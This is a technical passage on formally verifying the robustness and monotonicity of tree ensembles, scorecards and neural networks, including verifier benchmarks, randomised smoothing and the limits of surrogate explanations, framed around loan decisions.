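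A naive verifier would try every way of choosing one leaf from each tree. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each, that makes 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Most are impossible because no input reaches all the chosen leaves. Chen and colleagues used this fact to prove that, for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes the smaller of O(nᴷ) and O((2Kn)ᵈ) time. For the same 100 trees, the second expression is about 41 million with two features and about 10⁷⁶ with twenty. An ensemble is therefore hard to verify in the worst case when it has both many trees and many features.

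### Exact solvers and overlapping leaves

Kantchelian and colleagues used a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the smallest change of input that flips a tree ensemble's decision. Yes-or-no variables record which leaf the input reaches in each tree, and linear constraints keep these choices consistent. The answer is exact, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

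Chen and colleagues turned verifying a tree ensemble into a graph problem. Each leaf that some input in the perturbation box can reach becomes a node, and a line joins two leaves of different trees if some input reaches both. In the example with three trees, no line joins the first tree's leaf for values up to 10 and the second tree's leaf for values above 12. A clique is a set of nodes in which a line joins every pair. The verifier looks for cliques that contain one leaf from each tree.

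Such a clique always corresponds to a real input, because boxes that all overlap in pairs have a point in common. A leaf's box is one interval per feature. If every two intervals on a line overlap, the highest left end lies below the lowest right end, and everything between these two points belongs to all the intervals. This doesn't hold for every shape, since three discs can overlap in pairs without having a point in common. To verify the ensemble, the program has to find the clique with the worst total. The example has only three cliques, one for each row of the table, and the majority is right in all of them.

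A large ensemble has too many cliques to list, so the practical version of the method works in rounds. It first puts the trees into groups of two to four and lists the cliques within each group. The region where a clique's leaves overlap is also a box, so the program can treat each group as one larger tree. Adding the worst leaf score from each group gives a bound on the worst total score. This bound accounts for contradictions within groups but not between them. Each further round merges groups and tightens the bound, until one group is left and the bound is exact. A user can stop after any round and still have a sound result, which makes this an anytime algorithm.

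Chen and colleagues compared the mixed-integer program with the clique method on boosted ensembles. The program calculates exactly how far every feature can move before the decision changes, and the clique method calculates a lower bound on that distance.

| Dataset | Trees | Depth | Features | Exact, per input | Clique method, per input | Guaranteed distance as share of exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
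| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 8 | 0.06 s | 0.02 s | 86% |
| Web spam | 100 | 8 | 254 | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 8 | 784 | 6 min | 5 s | 100% |
| Particle collisions | 300 | 8 | 28 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |
| Digits, only 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 784 | 23 s | 0.6 s | 81% |

The exact solver was so slow on the full set of digits and on the particle collisions that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs instead of 500, so those two percentages are less precise than the others. The number of trees alone doesn't predict the solving time, since a thousand shallow trees took 23 seconds and 300 deeper ones took more than an hour. A common shortcut, letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, helped little, and on the particle collisions it still took 50 minutes and guaranteed only an eighth of the exact distance.

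These times are encouraging for a lender whose model uses a few dozen features. A validator could run the clique method overnight on every declined applicant in a sample of thousands. But when the margin of error falls between the guaranteed distance and the true one, the method returns "unknown", and only a slower computation can settle the case.

The method also works for boxes of any shape. A validator can fix some features and let the others vary over their entire range. If the decision can't change, the fixed features are a sufficient explanation.

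### Newer verifiers

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduced another anytime method, which calculates both an upper and a lower bound on an ensemble's output. Its running time was fairly constant across model sizes, but the gap between the bounds widened with more or deeper trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reported that exact verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles were faster to verify than random forests but less robust. The two kinds of ensemble also differed in the number and depth of their trees, so the comparison doesn't establish that boosting itself makes verification easier.

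Much of the recent work is about sensitivity, a different property from local robustness. An ensemble is sensitive to a feature, such as a protected attribute, if changing that feature alone can alter the decision for at least one input anywhere in the input space. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) studied this property for sums of trees in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use mixed-integer programming and steer the search towards realistic inputs, since earlier methods often returned examples far from the training data. They report results for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) counts the input regions in which an ensemble is sensitive.

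Varshney and colleagues also prove that verifying sensitivity is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1, for which local robustness under a box is easy to verify. For example, suppose a lender's scorecard gives 0 or 3 points for one feature, 0 or 5 for a second, 0 or 8 for a third, and 0 or 1 for a protected feature, and the lender approves applicants with at least 12 points. The protected feature affects the decision only for applicants whose other points total exactly 11, and finding out whether such an applicant can exist is the subset-sum problem. A local robustness check is easier because it needs only the lowest total in the box, rather than a combination that adds up to an exact number.

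Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked an ensemble of 100 boosted trees with a general-purpose SMT solver instead of a specialised verifier. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a formula of logic and arithmetic has a solution. The model predicts the risk of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground towards a river bank or another open edge during an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, with four features: groundwater depth, distance to the open edge, slope, and the strength of the shaking. Kumar wrote the ensemble as one formula of nested if-then-else expressions and used the solver to look for inputs that break any of four rules, one of which was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. The solver found violations of all four rules, each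 within a second.

An EBM trained on the same data also broke all four rules, but one of its violations took the solver 1,331 seconds to find. The EBM is more readable than the boosted ensemble, but its six two-feature terms alone had about 23,400 parts when written as a formula, compared with the ensemble's 2,380 leaves. Without those terms, the EBM would have been purely additive, so Kumar would not have needed a solver for a rule of this kind.

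### Large-spread ensembles

If contradictions between trees make verification difficult, one remedy is to train ensembles that have none. Calzavara and colleagues call this "verifiable learning". For changes of up to k, they define an ensemble as large-spread if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

A feature with the value x can move anywhere between x − k and x + k. This interval is 2k wide, so it can't contain thresholds from two different trees if those thresholds are more than 2k apart. In the example with changes of up to 2, thresholds in different trees would have to be more than 4 apart, as 12 and 17 are. At a value of 14, a change can affect only the tree that splits at 12. At 15 it can affect neither tree, and at 16 only the tree that splits at 17. The thresholds 10 and 12, which caused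 the contradiction, are too close together.

In a large-spread ensemble, the smallest changes that make two trees fail therefore involve different features, so making both changes at once makes both trees fail. To verify a majority vote, the program first finds the smallest change that makes each tree fail, using the single-tree method. If fewer than half of the trees can fail, the decision is robust. Otherwise the program sorts the changes by size and combines the smallest ones until a majority of the trees fail, for example 51 out of 101. The size of the combined change is the largest of the individual sizes under a box, and their sum with a p = 1 budget. If it exceeds k, the decision is robust.

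This takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total, where the second term is for sorting. An ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most about 13,000 nodes. A shared budget makes scorecards NP-hard to verify, but it is easy to handle here. Each tree has one vote, so it is always best to take the failures that use the least budget first, and the knapsack problem doesn't arise.

#### Training them

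Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard. On the datasets that Calzavara and colleagues tried, pruning alone would have failed anyway, because any two trees from an ordinary forest violated the large-spread condition. The important features appeared in many trees, often with the same thresholds.

Their training algorithm therefore also moves thresholds. It trains a forest several times larger than necessary and picks one tree at random. It then repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest features in conflict with the trees already chosen. Where two thresholds are too close, it lowers the smaller and raises the larger by random amounts, repeating this until no conflicts remain. If it reaches a limit on the number of attempts first, it discards the new tree. For larger ensembles, it can first divide the features into groups and train a separate set of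 trees on each, since trees with no feature in common can't conflict. Training 75 trees took at most 145 seconds. With 101 trees and the largest changes, it took about half an hour on one dataset.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the result on four tasks: telling T-shirts from dresses, telling handwritten twos from sixes, detecting malware, and detecting web spam. The table gives their figures for ensembles of 101 trees of depth 6, with input changes limited to the largest box they tried.

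| Task | k | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary forest | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Twos and sixes | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Some figures for the ordinary forests are ranges because the verifier ran out of time on part of the test set. On images, the restriction lowered accuracy only slightly and improved robustness a great deal. On web spam, it lowered accuracy by nine points and raised robust accuracy by one point. On malware, the 101 large-spread trees were only as accurate as an ordinary forest of 25 shallower trees, so the restriction removed the benefit of the larger ensemble. The loss was nearly as large at the smallest changes, where accuracy fell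 from 98% to 89%.

Calzavara and colleagues attribute the loss to the features that the restricted models can use. On malware data, ordinary forests relied heavily on a few numerical features, while large-spread forests used categorical features or features with widely separated values. An error in such a feature must be larger to cross a threshold, which also explains the gain in robustness.

They measured verification times only on the digits. Their verifier, CARVE, handled the whole test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA, an existing exact verifier for ordinary forests, took 14,448 seconds with a limit of one minute and 64 GB per image, and failed on 190 images. With ten minutes per image, it left 166 undecided. The two verifiers ran on different forests, so both the restriction and the choice of verifier may contribute to the 112-fold difference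 in time.

All four datasets have at least 254 features, which makes it easier to keep the trees' thresholds far enough apart. If a card utilisation figure may be wrong by up to 5 percentage points, thresholds on utilisation in different trees must be more than 10 points apart, so at most ten trees can use that feature. With hundreds of features, the other trees can use different ones. A lender with twenty features might have to accept a much smaller ensemble or a larger loss of accuracy, and these experiments don't show which.

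#### Boosted ensembles

Boosting adds up scores instead of counting votes, so trees no longer carry equal weight. Under a box, this does not change how hard verification is. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues add up the values of the worst leaf that the box can reach in each tree. For an ordinary ensemble this sum is only a bound, because the worst leaves of different trees may require incompatible feature values. In a large-spread ensemble they are always compatible, so the sum is exact. With a shared budget, the unequal scores make verification a knapsack problem again, but the dynamic program for scorecards still works, with one entry per tree instead of one per feature.

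Restricted training is simpler for boosted trees than for forests. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a boosting library, so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use another threshold too close to it on the same feature. The list of permitted splits shrinks with every tree, so training may have to stop early. Under a box, accuracy matched ordinary boosting at every size of change, at 97% on clothing images, 99% on digits and 99% on web spam. They suggest that the restriction harms boosting less because each tree learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones. With limits on the number of changed features or on the total change, accuracy fell by up to three percentage points on web spam.

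On web spam with the largest input changes, SILVA, given ten seconds per input, could only bound the ordinary ensemble's robust accuracy between 61% and 97%. For the large-spread ensemble, the exact robust accuracy was 96%. The large-spread restriction doesn't always improve robustness. On clothing with the largest total change, the large-spread ensemble's robust accuracy was 66%, compared with 72% for ordinary boosting.

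This time the speed comparison used ordinary ensembles with as many trees and nodes as the large-spread ones. At the largest changes, verifying 500 clothing images took 4 seconds for the large-spread ensemble and 3,448 for the ordinary one. For 500 web pages, the times were 4 and 2,142 seconds. On the digits, SILVA was as fast as the new verifier and sometimes faster. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, except that particular cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

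### How monotone constraints work

A second restriction, monotonicity, is far more common in practice than large spread. Lenders already use it for reasons that have little to do with verification. Kumar notes that XGBoost, another popular boosting library, and EBMs both have a setting that makes the score only rise, or only fall, as a chosen feature increases. The training algorithm enforces this while it builds each tree.

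Suppose the score should never fall as income rises, and the training algorithm is evaluating a split at an income of 40,000. It accepts the split only if the value on the high-income side, say 0.4, is at least as large as the value on the low-income side, say −0.2. This check is not enough, because the algorithm may later split the low-income side by payment record and give people with a clean record 0.6. The score of someone with a clean record would then fall by 0.2 when her income rose past 40,000. A common solution is to use the midpoint of the two original values, here 0.1, as a ceiling for every later leaf on the low-income side and a floor for every later leaf on the high-income side.

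The finished tree is monotone. Two applicants who differ only in income follow the same path until a split on income separates them. The one with the lower income then ends in a leaf whose value is at or below the midpoint of that split, and the other in a leaf whose value is at or above it. If no split separates them, they get the same value.

If every tree in a sum is monotone in a feature, so is the sum, because raising the feature doesn't lower any of the terms. Monotonicity, unlike robustness, can therefore be verified tree by tree. Kumar used this to check a constrained ensemble of 100 trees after training. Checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total. Checking the whole ensemble directly, which requires the solver to compare two copies of it, took 480 seconds and gave the same answer. However, an ensemble can be monotone even if some of its trees aren't, because one tree's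 rise may outweigh another's fall, so a failed check on one tree doesn't settle whether the ensemble is monotone.

### Verifying a whole box at one corner

If a model's score is monotone in every feature, with a known direction for each, the lowest score in a box is at the corner where every feature takes its least favourable value. Moving from any other point in the box to that corner, one feature at a time, never raises the score, so no point in the box scores lower than the corner.

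An approval is therefore robust over the whole box exactly when the model approves the application at that corner. For a refusal, the validator evaluates the opposite corner. This check is sound and complete and takes a single run of the model.

The applicant used 28% of her card limit and earned 41,000. Rerunning an ordinary boosted ensemble at 31% utilisation and an income of 39,000 would test only that one altered application. If the ensemble is monotone in both features, the same rerun is enough to check every combination of errors up to 3 percentage points in utilisation and 2,000 in income.

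The argument doesn't depend on the model's internal structure, so it applies to an ensemble of a thousand deep trees and to a neural network with a million weights. One simple way to make such a network monotone is to allow only nonnegative weights between its units and activation functions that never decrease, since each layer then preserves the direction of a change. People could not understand the resulting network by reading it, but a validator could verify it over a box very quickly.

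Real models usually have some features without a natural direction, such as the purpose of a loan. A verifier can still set the monotone features to their worst values and search only over the others. For tree ensembles, the bound by Chen and colleagues then depends only on the number of remaining features, so an ensemble with twenty features, eighteen of them monotone, is about as hard to verify as one with two features.

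### What monotonicity leaves open

The one-corner check requires the allowed inputs to form a box. If the features share a budget, the worst corner may be out of reach, and the validator has to decide which features to move and how far. Verification can then be NP-hard even when the model is monotone in every feature, as it is for the scorecard that encodes the subset-sum problem. A limit on the number of wrong entries is manageable when it is low. With twenty monotone features and at most two errors, each within its own limits, the validator runs the model on all 190 pairs, setting both features in each pair to their worst values. Cases with one error need no separate check, since a second error at its worst value can't improve the result.

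Monotonicity also fixes the direction of a change without limiting its size, as the 15-point drop at 30% card use in the first scorecard shows. The corner check would immediately detect such a jump if it changed the decision for an applicant close to the threshold, but preventing it requires a limit on how fast the score can change, or training that directly rewards robustness.

Monotonicity also doesn't determine which decision the model reaches at a given point. One of Kumar's rules was that the model must not predict lateral spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. Kumar constrained an EBM to be monotone in all four features, which reduced its accuracy considerably, and it then satisfied the other three rules. It still narrowly broke this one, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 metres. If the constraints hold for every term of the EBM, finding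 this violation didn't require a solver, because the highest prediction under the rule must occur at a depth just over 5 metres, with the steepest slope and the strongest shaking allowed. One evaluation there would have shown that the model breaks the rule.

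## Verifying neural networks without explaining them

A neural network verifier works directly from the network's weights and doesn't require an explanation of what any part of the network means. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that people need such programs because the structure of large networks makes them incomprehensible, and so impossible to reason about by hand. Most verifiers follow the same procedure. The user states a property, the program calculates bounds on the output, and where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. The exception is a network that is monotone by design, for which checking one corner of a box of inputs is enough.

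### Stating the property

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Users usually write it as a description of a counterexample. For the applicant with 28% utilisation and an income of 41,000, the description might be "utilisation between 25% and 31%, income between 39,000 and 43,000, everything else unchanged, and a score below 0.85". If the verifier proves that no input fits the description, the approval is robust. If it finds an input that fits, anybody can run the network on that input and see the refusal.

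The set can cover more than the inputs near one person. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that networks that advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions always answer "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Monotonicity can be written in the same format if the description contains two copies of the network whose inputs differ in one feature.

### Bounding the output

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units. Each adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The simplest way to bound the output is to pass intervals instead of numbers through the layers. Each unit computes the lowest and highest totals its input intervals allow and replaces negative ones with zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and the resulting bounds are sound.

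It is often too loose, though. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval for the sum is [0, 2]. But the sum equals the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. The interval method allows x to be 1 for one unit and −1 for the other at the same time. Adding up the worst leaves of several trees makes the same error when no single input can reach all of those leaves. A validator trying to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 gets the answer "unknown".

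Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the sum is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the units swap roles and the sum has the same range. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels, leaving an upper bound of 1 on the sum. Lines give a tighter bound than intervals here because they preserve how each unit depends on the input. For a lower bound, the verifier can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, since it never exceeds ReLU(z), and can search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

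Linear bounds can also be loose. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) outputs 0 for negative x, then rises to its maximum of ½ and stays there. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1, and the best linear bounds give ¾. Splitting on the sign of x tightens the linear bound to exactly ½, because both units output 0 for negative x, and for positive x the first outputs x and the second at least x − ½, so their difference is at most ½.

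### Why the number of cases can explode

A unit needs no split if its total has the same sign throughout the box. In a very narrow box, this may be true of every unit. The network is then linear on the box, and the verifier only has to add up the worst-case contribution of each feature, as for a linear score. Otherwise, it splits the problem by the sign of an undecided unit, or cuts the box in half along one feature, and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops the parts where the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. This procedure, called branch and bound, can always reach an answer in principle for ReLU networks, because the network is linear once every unit's sign is fixed.

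A network with n undecided units can have 2ⁿ cases. Each aircraft network has 300 units, so it can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Verifying a neural network is hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Suppose each input between 0 and 1 represents a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. If one output adds up the clause units and a second adds up these expressions for all inputs, both can be zero at once exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast on all networks with a single hidden layer could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can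 be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting. It treats a unit's value before and after the ReLU as two separate variables and starts from an assignment in which the two may not match. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits on a unit only when repairs fail to resolve its mismatch. Many units never need a split. Earlier specialised verifiers could handle a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

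### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on current verifiers comes from a yearly competition that runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, solved 94% of the cases by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

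Almost a third of the cases come from one benchmark of tiny networks that classify sentences. Without that benchmark, the winner's share is 91%. The table shows the winner's results on seven of the benchmarks (time limits marked "about" are averages).

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
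| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Detecting malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | about 100 s | 150 of 150 |
| Small images, transformer networks | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

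The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table was easy to verify, but some of its properties let only a single pixel change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller and were much harder, partly because they contain operations that are more difficult to bound than ReLUs. The three small-image benchmarks also exclude cases that a basic bound method could verify, so the success rates would be higher on a random sample of images.

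Verifying the aircraft networks has become much faster since 2017. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 cases within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Four tools also solved all 100 cases in a benchmark of networks that encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, so even networks built from an NP-complete problem can be easy to verify in practice.

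One entry, SuperSimple, shows how much verification depends on splitting. It looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, but never splits. On the sentence classifiers, it found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 true properties. The winner, which uses the same library for its bounds, proved all 418.

Verifiers can also prove or disprove monotonicity for networks that were not constrained during training. One benchmark covers networks that perform tasks inside computer systems, such as estimating how many results a database query will return. Some of its properties require a larger output for a larger input, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark. For the aircraft networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties in a new benchmark.

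### Wrong answers

A tool gains 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 main track gave at least one wrong answer. Their counts ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, which do little harm because anyone can catch them by rerunning the network. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. A false proof is much worse for a validator because it comes with no counterexample to check.

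Verifiers sometimes claim false proofs. One benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that CORA claimed 18 proofs on this benchmark and NeuralSAT claimed 12, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in all 50 cases. Whether the 30 proofs counted as wrong depended on rounding. None did when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine, but all did when it could miss by a millionth. On the images with 100 classes, allowing the same margin made 19 of NNV's 190 claimed proofs count as errors.

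The tolerance exists because computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that flipped the decision on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly, in one fixed software environment. A lender that verifies a network on one system and runs it on another has the same problem with applicants extremely close to the cut-off.

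Some claims can't be judged from the scores. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, against 123 for the overall winner. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly every case with a counterexample, so a program that always answered "robust" would have scored just as well. ACT's proofs may be correct, but its perfect score is weak evidence that they are.

Scorecards have the advantage that a validator can recheck their proofs by hand, whereas a network verifier may have gone through thousands of cases to reach its one-word answer. In the long term, the organisers aim to make verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a careful validator could run two independently written verifiers and treat any disagreement as "unknown".

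### Randomised smoothing

Branch and bound is too slow for many large networks. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the model, so it works on networks of any size and on tree ensembles. But it changes the model, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g takes an input x, adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every feature. Suppose f approves a noisy copy of the application with probability p, where p is more than ½. Then g also approves every application within distance

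R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

The formula comes from the least favourable classifier consistent with p. This classifier approves everything on one side of a flat boundary and refuses everything on the other, with the boundary Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. If the application moves a distance r straight towards the boundary, the probability of approval falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches ½ when r = R. The probability can't fall faster for any other classifier with the same p at x.

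The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from samples. If f approves all of 10,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. If f approved all of 100,000 copies, the radius would rise only to 3.8σ. There is a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading. If it was not, the certificate covers every input within the radius.

The certificate applies only to g, so a lender that certified g but kept using f would have proved nothing about its own decisions, just as a proof about a surrogate proves nothing about the black box. To benefit, it would have to deploy g, which means running the network thousands of times per applicant. More noise gives a larger radius but also blurs real differences between applicants, so accuracy tends to fall. Gaussian noise makes little sense for features such as the purpose of a loan or the number of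 missed payments, which need other kinds of noise with their own formulas.

The radius R is measured in ordinary straight-line distance, so the more features change at once, the less each can change. If all d features can change independently by up to the same amount, the guarantee covers a change of only R/√d in each. For a radius of 0.8, that is 0.18 with 20 features and 0.014 with 3,072. A validator who wants to allow for independent errors in every entry of a form therefore gets a much weaker guarantee from smoothing than the radius suggests.

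### Training networks that are easier to certify

Another approach is to train the network so that simple bounds work well on it. During training, the program calculates interval bounds for a box around each example and penalises the network if the worst output within the bounds is wrong. This tends to produce weights that leave few units undecided. Developers often combine this penalty with one for the worst altered input that a quick search can find.

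Ladner and colleagues give results for six image networks trained with such a mixture. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN could prove robustness within 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. For changes of up to 8 levels, the corresponding network had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinary training gets well over 90% accuracy on these photographs, so training for certification loses a lot of accuracy, and the loss grows steeply as larger changes are allowed. The loss on loan data could be very different.

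This training also doesn't always make verification fast. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of all test images for the six networks, and on 14% for a wider network trained for changes of 2 levels. Of the two networks trained for such changes, the wider one had the higher ordinary accuracy, at 85.4%, but the lower certified accuracy, at 60.3%. Its certified accuracy would be about 75% if every unfinished case were robust, so the lower figure may partly reflect the verifier's limits.

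Training against the worst inputs that a search can find doesn't guarantee robustness either. The small sentence classifiers were trained this way, on the same kind of boxes as in the competition, but 61% of the properties were false.

### Networks, trees and additive models on the same terms

The table compares what a validator can get for each kind of model. The figures for stumps come from Wang and colleagues, and those for the boosted ensemble come from Chen and colleagues.

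| Model | Allowed changes | Guarantee | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or other purely additive model | box | exact | a small fraction of a second |
| 20 stumps | shared budget | exact | up to 0.11 s |
| Single tree | box or shared budget | exact | one pass through the leaves |
| 300 boosted trees, 28 features | box | exact | 68 min |
| The same ensemble | box | sound, may return "unknown" | 1.3 s |
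| Network with 128 hidden units, 30 inputs | box | exact | under 20 s |
| Image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | small box | exact in 80% of the selected cases | under 100 s |
| Any smoothed model | shared budget | holds with a chosen probability | thousands of runs of the model |

The times were measured in different years and on different machines, and the ensemble's exact time is the time to find the smallest change that flips the decision, which is more than a yes-or-no answer. Even so, a small network can be easier to verify than a large tree ensemble, although people can read neither.

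Widening the box hardly slows the verification of an additive model or a single tree. For a tree ensemble, a wider box contains more combinations of leaves. For a network, it leaves more units undecided, and each can double the number of cases. A verifier may therefore handle a network easily when income can be off by up to 1% but fail when it can be off by up to 20%.

### Networks for loan data, and language models

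Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers are the closest in size to a network for loan data. They have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, and two tools gave a definite answer in every case within 20 seconds. A lender with a few dozen features and a network of that size can probably expect exact answers for single applicants. But the classifiers' inputs are coordinates that represent a sentence, whereas loan records also contain counts and categories, so the validator would have to check the categories separately or encode them in the property.

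The sentence classifiers also show how far verification is from handling language models. The verifier never examines the separate language model that turns each sentence into the 30 coordinates. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, converted them into coordinates and took the smallest box containing them. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

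Large language models have billions of parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as the transformers on which the leading tool failed to settle 77 of 200 cases. The property to be verified is also hard to state. A box describes an error in someone's income well, but nothing comparable describes all the ways to rephrase a question, and no formula on the output separates harmful advice from harmless advice.

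## What post-hoc explanations show about robustness

Many lenders produce a LIME or SHAP report for each decision, but verifiers for tree ensembles and neural networks don't use explanations. LIME's report describes a surrogate model, and researchers also treat SHAP values as the weights of a linear surrogate. A surrogate can support a robustness claim only if somebody proves a bound on how much its output can differ from the original model's on every input in the perturbation set.

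### From the surrogate to the model

Wei and colleagues write this condition as an inequality. If f is the model, f̂ the surrogate, f₀ a reference and C the set of inputs to cover, then

max D(f, f₀) ≤ max D(f, f̂) + max D(f̂, f₀),

where each maximum runs over all inputs in C. The model's worst deviation from the reference is at most the worst gap between model and surrogate plus the surrogate's own worst deviation. The inequality holds for any D that satisfies the triangle inequality, such as the absolute difference between two scores.

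The applicant's score is 0.90 and the cut-off is 0.85, so her margin is 0.05. Her present score can serve as a constant reference, and C can be the box of possible errors in her application. Suppose a linear surrogate stays within 0.02 of 0.90 throughout the box. If it also stays within 0.02 of the ensemble's score there, the ensemble's score is at least 0.86 and the approval is robust. If the surrogate and the ensemble can differ by as much as 0.04, the two bounds add up to 0.06, which is more than the margin, so the validator can't tell from them whether the approval is robust.

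The surrogate's worst deviation is easy to calculate because the surrogate is linear or a small tree. The gap between the surrogate and the model also needs a bound that holds for every input in C, and in 2022 Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that supplied one. They add that finding the worst gap may be no easier than finding the model's worst deviation directly. For example, when the model is a tree ensemble and the surrogate is a small tree, the gap is a sum of trees with one more tree than the ensemble. A verifier that can bound the gap can therefore usually bound the ensemble without the surrogate.

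*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on how fast the model can change also bounds the gap between the model and a linear surrogate. Suppose the model's score changes by at most l per unit of distance, and the surrogate, whose weight vector α has length ‖α‖, matches the model exactly at the applicant. At a distance r, the gap is then at most (‖α‖ + l)r. Adding the surrogate's own change, which is at most ‖α‖r, limits the change in the model's score to (2‖α‖ + l)r. But the starting assumption already limits that change to lr. If l and ‖α‖ are both 1 and the margin is 0.05, we can prove robustness up to a distance of 0.05 directly, but only up to about 0.017 through the surrogate.

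### Average fidelity and narrow faults

LIME chooses its surrogate by minimising an average error over samples, but a small average does little to limit the worst error. Suppose a model's score drops by 0.5 on a stretch that covers 0.1% of one feature's range, and a surrogate misses the drop but matches the model everywhere else. The average gap is 0.0005, and the worst gap is a thousand times larger.

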